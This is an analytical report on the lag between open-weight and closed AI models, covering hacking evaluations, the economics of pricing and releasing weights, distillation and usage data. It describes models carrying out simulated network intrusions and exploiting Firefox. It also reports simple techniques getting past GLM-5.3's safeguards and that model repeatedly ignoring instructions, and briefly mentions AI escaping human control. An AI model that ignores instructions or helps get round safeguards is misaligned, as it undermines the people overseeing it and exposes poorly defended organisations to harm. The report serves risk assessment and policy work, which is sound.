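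The security firm Irregular tested K3 on a copy it hosted itself and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did well on short technical tasks. It was also the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on that suite. Closed models began completing scenarios in early 2026, which implies that open-weight models lag by around half a year. On the hardest suite, open-ended research into real software, K3 made progress but did not complete any tasks. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to knowledge of hacking than to reliability over a long operation.

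### Objections to the Kimi K3 assessment

Two tests are a narrow basis for judging a model. K3's position on CAISI's hacking scale came from ExploitBench alone, which covers one component of one browser, so the institutes gave it a wider margin of error. Small changes in set-up also affect scores. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench earlier in July, and the joint assessment scored it at 24%, a difference equal to about a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2. An error of that size is far too small to explain the gap between K3 and the closed models, and the range and Irregular's tests also indicate that K3 was behind. The assessment is good evidence that K3 was well behind in July, though it does not reliably show by how many months.

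A related complaint is that the tests may have understated what K3 can do. Each attempt on the range stopped at 100 million tokens, and a slow but steady model could hit that limit while still making progress. Garg and colleagues found that a limit on messages had considerably reduced some open models' performance on another security test. UK AISI acknowledges that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not specially tune them. On its short tasks, however, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models when the institute allowed 20 times as many tokens. Better elicitation would probably shorten the lag somewhat, and an attacker with money and patience would have a reason to try.

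The institutes tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. This makes for a fairer comparison of skill, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. But the results don't show how much help a member of the public could get from each model, since the public gets the closed models with filters and monitoring, while K3 attempted everything the institutes asked of it. An attacker whom the closed developers would block may therefore get more help from K3, which scored 32%, than from a stronger model that refuses.

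Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, cited the results as proof of American dominance in AI. CAISI's evaluations have a competitive side. Its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking also covered how often the model repeated Chinese government talking points and how few people had downloaded it. But a British institute co-signed the K3 figures, and Irregular's separate results are consistent with them. Lutnick's inference from the figures is weaker, because the institutes compared a Chinese open-weight model with American closed ones, and their results cannot separate a country's lead from the lead of closed models over open ones. Lambert and Brand estimate that American open-weight models would have trailed further than Chinese ones.

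### GLM-5.3

Within weeks, K3 lost its place as the strongest open-weight model for hacking. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On CyberGym, a test of detecting flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, which showed no lag on that test.

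Outside tests support the jump in GLM-5.3's cyberattack capability. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This is consistent with Z.ai's figure of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, as CAISI had measured 21 to 24% for GLM-5.2. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

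Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) drew a stronger conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They wrote that the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April was now open to everyone. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and gains if customers and governments see open weights as reckless. Its account of GLM-5.3's hacking ability is easier to trust, because the researchers cited CAISI, which on 17 September had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. They also acknowledged that defenders can use the model.

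Barry's cyber index for Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. If GLM-5.3 had fully matched Mythos Preview, it would have been only about four months behind in August. The index must therefore either rank GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview or measure the lag from a date after GLM-5.3's release.

### Exploits from published security fixes

Epoch AI also tried GLM-5.3 on software that people were using. When a software maker publishes the code of a security fix, it reveals where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until the update reaches them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry et al., 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 received only the information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. The model built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could have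 read files from a person's computer once that person visited a prepared web page.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any host refused the work, although the researchers had presented it as a security exercise.

The $1,000 figure excludes early trials and the construction of a realistic offline test environment. With those included, the Firefox work cost more than $100,000. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack. The study therefore shows that one widely used program was vulnerable to an open model, but gives little idea of how many others are. The researchers reported a previously unknown flaw that the attacks on the latest versions had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in the release of 27 October. Both browsers now ship updates weekly, but a model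 that can build an attack in a day or two is still faster.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

UK AISI published the first official test of K3.1 Pro on 8 December 2026, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute ran the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones. According to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026), the first range represents a small company that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods disabled. Both models used the same harness. Mythos 5 ran without its safeguards, and K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot sells it.

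Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gave the results:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | completed in 3 of 10 attempts | completed in 2 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life, harder version | completed once | came close |
| Zero Energy | not completed | not completed |

K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, which does not show that K3.1 Pro is the better hacker. With so few attempts, the true success rates could be anywhere from about 7 to 65% for K3.1 Pro and 3 to 56% for Mythos 5, so the results support calling the models "comparable" but nothing stronger. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so the institute did not need to jailbreak or modify it, and a successful attack cost about $42.

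Mythos 5 dates from June, so K3.1 Pro's weights appeared about five months after the closed model they matched. That lag is longer than the 64 days Raschka measured for general ability. Two newer closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed Zero Energy. UK AISI concludes that open-weight models' lag in hacking has stayed at roughly four to seven months.

The estimates for individual models vary, but those for hacking are mostly consistent with that range:

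| Open model | Tester | What the tester measured | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | general ability | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | network attack | over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | general ability | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | hacking | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | short hacking tasks | 4 months |
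| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | network attack | just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI | network attack | about 5 months |

### Trailing the frontier and passing a dangerous level

Open models can become more dangerous even if they don't get closer to the frontier. If the lag stays constant, their ability rises as fast as the frontier does. Late in 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the Cybench hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. At that time no publicly tested model, open or closed, could complete one of Irregular's scenarios. A year later Moonshot's newest open model could take over a small company network with basic protection in three attempts out of ten, although the lag had shortened by a few months at most over that year.

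For a possible victim, what a model can do matters more than how far it trails the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to break into stronger networks doesn't make a clinic with outdated software any safer from K3.1 Pro. An attacker also doesn't need a model that usually succeeds. At K3's rate of one success in ten, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Against a real company, however, each failed attempt might raise an alarm, and the ranges don't test for that.

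The lag still gives defenders time to prepare. According to UK AISI, defenders with access to the best closed models can use this time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same ability without safeguards. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during its restricted release, according to Fasano and colleagues. A lag of four to seven months may be enough for a browser maker that updates weekly, but it is short for a hospital or factory that updates its machines once a year.

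None of these tests identifies the point at which a model becomes dangerous in itself. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and UK AISI cautions that success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended one. Epoch's Firefox study comes closest because it used a real, up-to-date target, but Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall. It is reasonable to conclude that open-weight models can now harm poorly defended organisations, but the threat to well-defended ones remains unproven.

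For closed developers, the lag affects pricing and safeguards differently. A lead of a few months can support a higher price however capable the follower is, but the value of a safeguard depends on whether an open model already offers the ability it restricts. Blocking network attacks of the kind Mythos 5 could carry out in June prevented more harm then than it does now that K3.1 Pro will do the same for $42. No tested open model can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, so blocking that still keeps the ability from users. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open models will match it between March and June 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in an assessment that Martin quotes, also expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

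## What economic reasoning predicts when a near-equal model can be downloaded

A lead of a few months is worth having only if customers will pay more for the better model for long enough to cover the cost of training it. Simple calculations show how the open alternative affects how much more they will pay and for how long, and they produce predictions that can be tested against sales figures and developers' decisions.

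### The price ceiling

A customer who can use an open model will choose a closed one only if it leaves the customer at least as well off. Suppose a finished task is worth $100, the closed model succeeds 80% of the time and the open one 70%, and an attempt with the open model costs $3. The open model gives the customer an expected gain of $70 − $3 = $67. The closed model gives $80 minus its price, so the customer will pay at most $13 for it. In general:

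highest price = cost of the open model + value of the task × difference in success rates

No single company can easily raise the $3 price, because many hosts can sell access to the same weights. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) makes this point about R1, whose price depended on the cost of renting chips rather than on one seller's decision.

If an attempt with the closed model costs its developer $5 in computing, the margin disappears well before the quality gap does:

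| Open model's success rate | Highest price for the closed model | Developer's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $43 | $38 |
| 60% | $23 | $18 |
| 70% | $13 | $8 |
| 78% | $5 | $0 |
| 80% | $3 | −$2 |

The ceiling also depends on how much the task is worth and how much damage a failure does. With the same ten-point gap, a task worth $10 has a ceiling of $4, which is less than the closed model costs to run, while a task worth $1,000 has a ceiling of $103. If each failure also causes $100 of damage, the ceiling for the original task rises from $13 to $23.

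If the customer can instead check results for free and retry, the open model finishes the task in an average of 1.43 attempts, which cost $4.29. The closed model needs 1.25 attempts, so it becomes the more expensive choice if its price exceeds $3.43 per attempt. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which overstates both models' chances when a task is beyond them. The comparison still suggests that closed models will keep their premium longest where mistakes are expensive and hard to notice.

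Customers also pay for things that are not in the download. Taboga lists the surrounding software, search systems, reliable servers, and a supplier that accepts legal liability. Switching costs money too, because a company has to rebuild its integrations and tests. If that costs $100,000 and the company runs 50,000 tasks a year, the ceiling rises by $2 per task in the first year. For a company that runs a million tasks, it rises by only ten cents, so the largest users have the most reason to switch.

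How much customers value quality varies a lot by task. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied weekly sales of model versions on the marketplace OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026. They estimate that, at equal prices, a one-standard-deviation advantage in capability multiplies a model's share of use by about twenty in programming but by less than two in trivia.

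A closed model facing a near-equal open one should lose either its price premium or its customers, starting with cheap, easily checked, high-volume work. If it keeps both for months on such work, the argument is wrong. Price cuts alone are a poor test because, as Zhang and colleagues found, developers rarely change the price of a model already on sale. They lose sales to newer models instead.

### How long a lead must last

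Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model and then earns $200 million a month from it, after paying for inference. It recovers the training cost in five months. If an equal open model ends those earnings after three months, the developer has earned $600 million and is $400 million short. If the open model arrives after eight months, the developer has earned $1.6 billion and is $600 million ahead.

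Some measured lags are shorter than this five-month threshold and others are longer. Kimi K3 was about three months behind by one index when its weights were released, while open models in 2026 were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks. A developer could therefore approve or cancel the same training run depending on which measure it thinks better reflects what its customers buy.

Earnings don't usually stop on the day an equal model appears. If a quarter of them continue, the developer with the three-month lead recovers the remaining $400 million after another eight months. By then, the developer and its competitors will probably have replaced their models. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks of its first month on sale and falls by 96% in a year. Large companies with long contracts probably move more slowly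 than OpenRouter's customers, who can switch models by changing one line of text.

Newer models from other developers, including closed ones, took about four-fifths of the lost share, and comparable models arrived more than once every two weeks. Removing the open models from the market might therefore lengthen a lead only slightly. Open models may do more to lower prices, because companies hosting the same weights compete away their margins, while a closed competitor tries to keep its margin.

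Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60% gross margin, a version must reach annualised revenue of about 2.6 to 3.1 times its training cost within a month of launch to repay that cost. The invented model above would meet this requirement, because its gross profit of $200 million a month corresponds to $4 billion of revenue a year at that margin, and it needs only $2.6 to 3.1 billion.

But the final training run is only a small part of a developer's spending. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* concludes that OpenAI probably did not recover the cost of developing GPT-5 during the model's four months as its leading product. The calculation compares gross profit with research spending in the four months before launch, though some of that research will also help with later models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability, as opposed to the value of one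 version, shrinks by roughly 40 to 50% a year.

Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* recounts an example that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used to defend this kind of spending. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, but also spends $1 billion in 2024 on the next model. Its accounts show a large loss even though the first model brought in twice what it cost to train. Dubach objects that the model may not earn that much if open models catch up within six months. If the $200 million arrives evenly over the year, the company needs six months to recover the $100 million, before any inference costs. All the profit then comes in the second half of the year, when an open model six months behind would already be available.

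A shorter lead doesn't always give a developer reason to cut its training budget. In the demand model of Zhang and colleagues, a developer level with its main rivals has 27% of the market. Its share rises to 46% if it moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead and drops to 14% if it falls equally far behind. A developer then has reason to attempt a large jump or leave the race, but little reason to keep pace. If leaders cut their budgets as the lag shortened, that would be evidence that close followers discourage investment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* instead reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, although part of that pays for inference.

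The effect of open models is harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between the best open model and the frontier fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between early 2024 and May 2026. They calculate that, if all closed developers stopped improving, this narrower gap would raise the rate at which a closed developer loses share from about 41% a year to 66%. The calculation treats everything outside their list of paid models as the open alternative, including free trials and many small models, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

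### Why a firm would give its weights away

Models and computing are what economists call complements: people use them together, so a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Suppose a cloud company makes $1 on the computing for each task, and its customers run 10 million tasks at $13 each. If a free model lowers the price to $4 and customers run 40 million tasks, the company's profit on computing rises from $10 million to $40 million. That increase would justify spending up to $30 million on a model to give away.

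The same company should keep the weights private if its model is good enough to sell. At a margin of $8 per task, a closed model would earn $80 million on 10 million tasks. Giving weights away therefore makes most sense for a company that has something else to sell and whose model is not the best. This describes chip makers, and it can also describe advertising companies, which need AI features for their services but charge advertisers rather than users.

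Taboga finds a precedent in open-source software. Microsoft was once hostile to Linux, a free operating system, but now supports it on its cloud service, and Amazon built a cloud business around free software it did not own. Free software moved profits to other parts of the industry and hurt companies that sold only what had become free. The comparison has limits, because volunteers wrote much of that software, while a company has to pay for an expensive training run to produce a large open model.

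Share prices followed a similar pattern after K3's launch. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) fell by 35% and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, fell by 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which have other large businesses, fell by about 1%. Taboga warns that these are raw price changes in a week that also included company earnings reports and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The changes therefore don't isolate K3's effect, but the difference between the two groups is what the argument predicts.

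The chip maker Nvidia lost 17% of its value after DeepSeek-R1's release, apparently because investors concluded that developers would need fewer chips for each model. But cheaper models should help companies that sell chips if lower prices increase use. Nvidia's sales nearly doubled in the following year, which fits this idea, though the growth of AI had many other causes.

A specialist such as Moonshot has no cloud or advertising business that would benefit from publishing its model, so it needs another reason to publish. A little-known follower gives up few sales by publishing, and gains users, outside improvements and tools designed around its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A follower short of chips gives up even fewer sales when other hosts serve customers it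 would have had to turn away. Moonshot was in this position just after K3's launch, when it paused new subscriptions.

Xu and colleagues analyse the choice with a model of two periods. A developer sets a fee and decides how much information, tooling and freedom to give a customer who builds an application. In the second period a competitor arrives. Openness helps the customer adapt the first developer's model, but it also makes switching to the competitor easier. Experience with the first model works against switching. The best strategy depends on how strong that experience effect is:

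- Weak: be fully open, charge a high fee while the customer stays, and accept that it will leave.
- Moderate: keep the high fee but restrict openness to make leaving harder.
- Strong: charge a low fee and open up partly again, since a customer with enough experience will stay anyway.

Openness therefore falls and then rises as customers become more attached to a model. This could explain why a company reverses its policy without changing its principles. But it is hard for a company to keep charging a high fee for a fully open model when its weights can be downloaded, unless the licence requires other hosts to pay.

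If these motives are the main ones, companies with complementary businesses should publish their models more readily than specialists, and any company should become more reluctant to publish as its model gets closer to being the best. A specialist that kept publishing the world's best model would be strong evidence against the theory. Meta already doesn't fit the theory neatly, because it has a huge advertising business but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights, after years of publishing Llama.

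### How much followers owe to leaders

In the original form of distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the chosen token alone because they also show which alternatives were nearly as likely. Closed services generally return only text, so an outside developer sends many questions, collects the answers, removes the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the remaining answers.

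DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
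| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests, so judging distillation by a single benchmark can be very misleading. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the computation needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but calls the evidence patchy. Part of that evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation may explain only part of the result.

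Followers' larger disadvantage is that they spend less on computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that distillation or the other ways of catching up close a gap of that size. Small companies can invent better methods, but the leaders have more computing for experiments and can pay researchers more. Followers can also copy published ideas, as academics did when they came close to matching Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But the leaders can copy followers too, most easily when the followers publish their weights and methods.

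Anthropic has accused Moonshot of collecting about 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, which Epoch AI assumes for a similar accusation against MiniMax, they would total about 34 billion tokens. That is more than eight times what DeepSeek used to train its student models, but only about 0.2% of the text in Kimi K2's pre-training. If the accusation is true, the exchanges could have contributed a lot to post-training, but there were too few of them to replace pre-training. According to Taboga, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3.

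There is also a reason to expect imitation to work less well on long tasks. A student learns from situations that its teacher got into. After a mistake of its own, it may be in a situation that none of the examples cover. If it has a probability ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, the probability of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. Reinforcement learning helps because the model practises in the situations it reaches, including those caused by its own errors. Followers that rely on imitation should therefore lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 showed this pattern in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, but that is only modest support because weaker training of any kind could also produce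 it.

A follower that depends on leaders' outputs must lag by at least the time it takes to collect them, train on them and test the result. Epoch AI suggests three months for a new training run alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that the lag can be shorter. It went on sale 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score as high on the index Raschka used. Moonshot already had K3 as a base and needed only more post-training, so it either learned from Fable 5.1 very quickly or reached that level without it.

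If open models depend heavily on the leading models, they should also never lead in a new ability, and they should fall further behind when the leaders withhold their best models. The first prediction is easier to check. K3's first place in Arena's web-page ranking is a small exception to it, because no model K3 could have learned from ranked higher. If open models came first in many kinds of work, that would be good evidence that they no longer need the leaders.

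### Caution in a close race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how a close follower could make the leader careless. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

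Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ, which makes its expected result at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore not try to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that:

leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows the leader a safety level of 0.8, or a 20% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader still wins, but to do so it has to cut safety to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

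Knowing more about capabilities can raise the chance of disaster. In a model of two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. Competitors can learn more about a follower from its published weights than from almost anything else.

This race has a single finish line and one winner, whereas AI developers release models every few weeks and can recover from second place. An open model affects the formula only when it is the leader's nearest competitor, as K3.1 Pro briefly was on one index in October 2026. Usually that competitor is another closed developer. The formula also covers only the leader's caution, although the follower's may matter as much. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can do little testing and publish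 a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

If the race argument holds, leaders will test for less time and loosen their safeguards when open models get closer. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average interval between releases by OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 213 days in the early period to 120 and then to 51. This may be a sign of hurry, but it doesn't prove that each model gets less testing, because several teams can test different models at once.

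### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time that a lag gives defenders. Companies and governments can use this time to repair software, train power grid operators, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment.

The argument depends on the frontier being easier to control than a fixed level of ability. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can keep track of the few companies able to do it. But reaching any given level of ability gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match frontier models that are at most a year older. A ban on spreading one dangerous ability therefore has to cover more people and machines each year.

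Controls on nuclear weapons have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* notes that they could work because the weapons need enriched uranium. Once an AI model's weights are public, there is no comparable material to control. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling which systems exist becomes less practical as the number of developers grows.

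The buffer can start before a closed model goes on sale, because its developer may notice the ability in internal tests. Toner therefore recommends better forecasting as well as modest delays to open releases. An industry that needs twelve months to adapt but gets five months' warning will be exposed for seven. Warning it two months earlier and delaying the open release by two months would reduce that to three.

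Toner doesn't claim that this buffer will always be enough. Progress might be too fast, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. The buffer is also meant for misuse by people and protects much less against AI systems that escape human control. If the buffer works, serious attacks should remain rare when open models reach an ability that leading developers revealed months before. Many successful attacks on weaknesses that defenders had known about throughout those months would show that the defenders had too little time or wasted it.

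The race model and the buffer argument both favour a long lag before a near-equal model can be downloaded. They conflict over openness about capabilities, because the leader can use the same information that helps defenders prepare to work out how much caution it must give up to stay ahead. Publishing detailed warnings about what a model can do, but not detailed rankings of who is closest to the front, might keep more of the benefit of openness, though in practice the same tests often provide both.

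### Unreleased models and automated research

The models that leading developers use in their own research before release may matter more than the public lag. If those models speed up research, the developer gets its next model sooner, and that model speeds up research further. Clark, who works at Anthropic, reports that participants in a workshop on automated AI research considered such research a possible source of a rapidly compounding advantage, but disagreed widely about how fast or how large the effect would be.

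Suppose a follower is four months behind, and the leader starts to progress 1.5 times as fast while the follower's speed stays the same. A year later, the follower would need ten months of work to reach the leader's current level. But the measured lag, which is the time since the leader passed the follower's current level, would be 6.7 months. Published lags would therefore show such an acceleration late and understate it.

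The effect is smaller if followers can speed up their research with almost the same tools. They can use their own open models and any closed model on sale, so the leader's only advantage is what its unreleased model adds. In April 2026, before Fable 5 and later models, Epoch AI described the gains from AI in research as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The argument would be supported if the lag clearly widened despite steady spending by open developers. The lags measured up to December 2026 don't show this, though any widening would take time to appear in them.

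The sales a developer gives up by keeping a model private depend on how followers catch up. The model in the earlier example needs five months of sales to pay for itself. Suppose a follower takes eight months to match it. If the follower learns mainly from the model's outputs, it can't start until the release, so the developer can use the model privately for three months and still have eight months of sales. If the follower makes progress on its own, it catches up eight months after the developer finished training, so three months of private use leave five months of sales, just enough to break even. A leader therefore has a reason to withhold its best model when followers rely on distillation, and a reason to sell quickly when they work independently.

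Some commentators go further and suspect that American companies keep finished models in reserve to answer competitors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3's launch, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms such a reserve. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's leading releases typically came one week after a competitor's. That is sooner than expected by chance, since competitors' leading releases were about five weeks apart on average. But this comparison includes only eight Anthropic releases, and the competitors included closed developers as well as open ones.

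## Usage and price data

If customers see open models as good substitutes for closed ones, they should move work to open models wherever those cost less, starting with cheap, easily checked tasks. Traffic data fit this prediction fairly well, but customers still spend a great deal on closed models.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers can easily switch between open and closed models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models there by tokens had open weights in August 2026, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. On 3 August, DeepSeek became the first open-weight developer to lead in number of requests, overtaking Google, which had led for 51 weeks.

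Google lost first place while its own traffic was growing. From September 2025, its weekly requests roughly tripled and DeepSeek's grew more than twelvefold, so much of DeepSeek's gain must have been new use.

Tunguz, a venture capitalist, estimates that open models process 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that go to models he can identify as open or closed. He also finds that use of open models jumps when new ones come out and that the leading open models keep changing. DeepSeek led early on, followed by MiniMax and Kimi models in late 2025 and early 2026, and then by newer ones from companies such as Xiaomi and Alibaba. Customers switch easily between open models, as well as from closed models to open ones.

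Most of this traffic goes to smaller, cheaper models, which developers often name "Flash". In November 2026 the newest version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led OpenRouter's weekly ranking with 55.4 trillion tokens, and the version before it came second with 17.5 trillion. Kimi K3.1 Pro came tenth with 4.4 trillion. Customers may lose little by choosing a small model. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 42 on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of the much larger Qwen3.8 (40) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (36).

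In the same ranking, Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model of similar ability to K3.1 Pro, processed 6.75 trillion tokens that week. That was 54% more than K3.1 Pro, although Opus 5.5's list price is twice as high. If customers used both models with a similar mix of input and output, they spent about three times as much on Opus 5.5. But K3.1 Pro had been on sale for only a few weeks. Its traffic rose by 56% in a week, while Opus 5.5's rose by 1%, so the balance may have changed since.

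Token counts are a poor measure of spending. From mid-August, DeepSeek charged at most $1.32 per million output tokens for V4-Flash, while Opus 5.5 costs $20. If the top-ranked model, the newer V4.1 Flash, costs the same as V4-Flash, and output prices are a fair guide to the whole bill, customers spent two to four times as much on Opus 5.5 as on V4.1 Flash.

OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't measure users or spending. A wordy model ranks higher than a concise one that does the same work. The rankings also leave out requests that customers keep private, everything people buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and everything companies run on their own machines.

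These omissions are large. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter had annualised revenue of $140 million in July from a fee of about 5% on its customers' spending. Those customers were therefore spending about $2.8 billion a year on all models, open and closed. That is about 4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Cloutier and colleagues put at more than $65 billion in August.

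OpenRouter's data also leave out a lot of open-model traffic. Cloutier and colleagues report that the hosting company Fireworks processed over 40 trillion tokens a day, or about 1,200 trillion a month. Sacra estimates OpenRouter's total at about 250 trillion a month.

Sacra reports that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen by about 60%, because OpenRouter charges a percentage of what customers spend and they now buy cheaper tokens. Sacra attributes this shift to developers increasingly using cheap open models for easier tasks and expensive models for the rest. Several software companies now make it easier to divide work this way by offering routing as a standard feature. As a result of this division, a closed developer can lose many of a customer's requests and still keep most of the customer's spending.

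### What developers report in a survey

Mozilla and SlashData, a research firm that surveys software developers, asked about 1,400 developers which models they use. Open models were slightly more common:

| Models used | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Open only | 29% |
| Both | 50% |
| Closed only | 21% |

In total, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. The three groups add up to 100%, so the figures appear to describe only developers who already use AI. Users of open models applied them to an average of 5.1 kinds of work, compared with 4.6 for users of closed models.

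Half the developers use both, as one would expect if they choose a model for each task. The survey doesn't show how much of the work goes to each, because it counts a developer who tries a small open model on a laptop the same as a company that runs K3 on a rented server. It may also be too old to measure the effect of K3, since Mozilla first published its report on 14 July, two days before K3 went on sale.

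Among 954 professional developers, open models reached production (use in a finished product or service) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla found that company size made little difference to the rate for open models. It concludes that the obstacle is a lack of good tools for running these models, since larger companies should have been able to overcome a lack of money.

The developers' own answers only partly support that conclusion. The most common difficulty was the cost of infrastructure or computing, at 27%, followed by security, privacy or compliance at 26%, maintenance at 24%, complex deployment at 23% and lack of specialised support at 22%. Only 17% said performance was not good enough.

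Mozilla also compared developers who had abandoned open models with those still using them. The two groups were about equally likely to name cost and compliance, but those who had left were 12 points more likely to name operational problems. Cost is a common complaint, but it doesn't seem to explain why developers leave. A customer who buys an open model through a host avoids most of the operational work, so that gap probably reflects problems with self-hosting more than with open models in general.

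Closed services also include things companies would otherwise have to arrange themselves. Mozilla lists security audits, compliance with American health-privacy rules, and promises not to retain customers' data.

Mozilla promotes open models, so it has an interest in the results. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The production gap is more credible than the high adoption figure because that gap is awkward for Mozilla.

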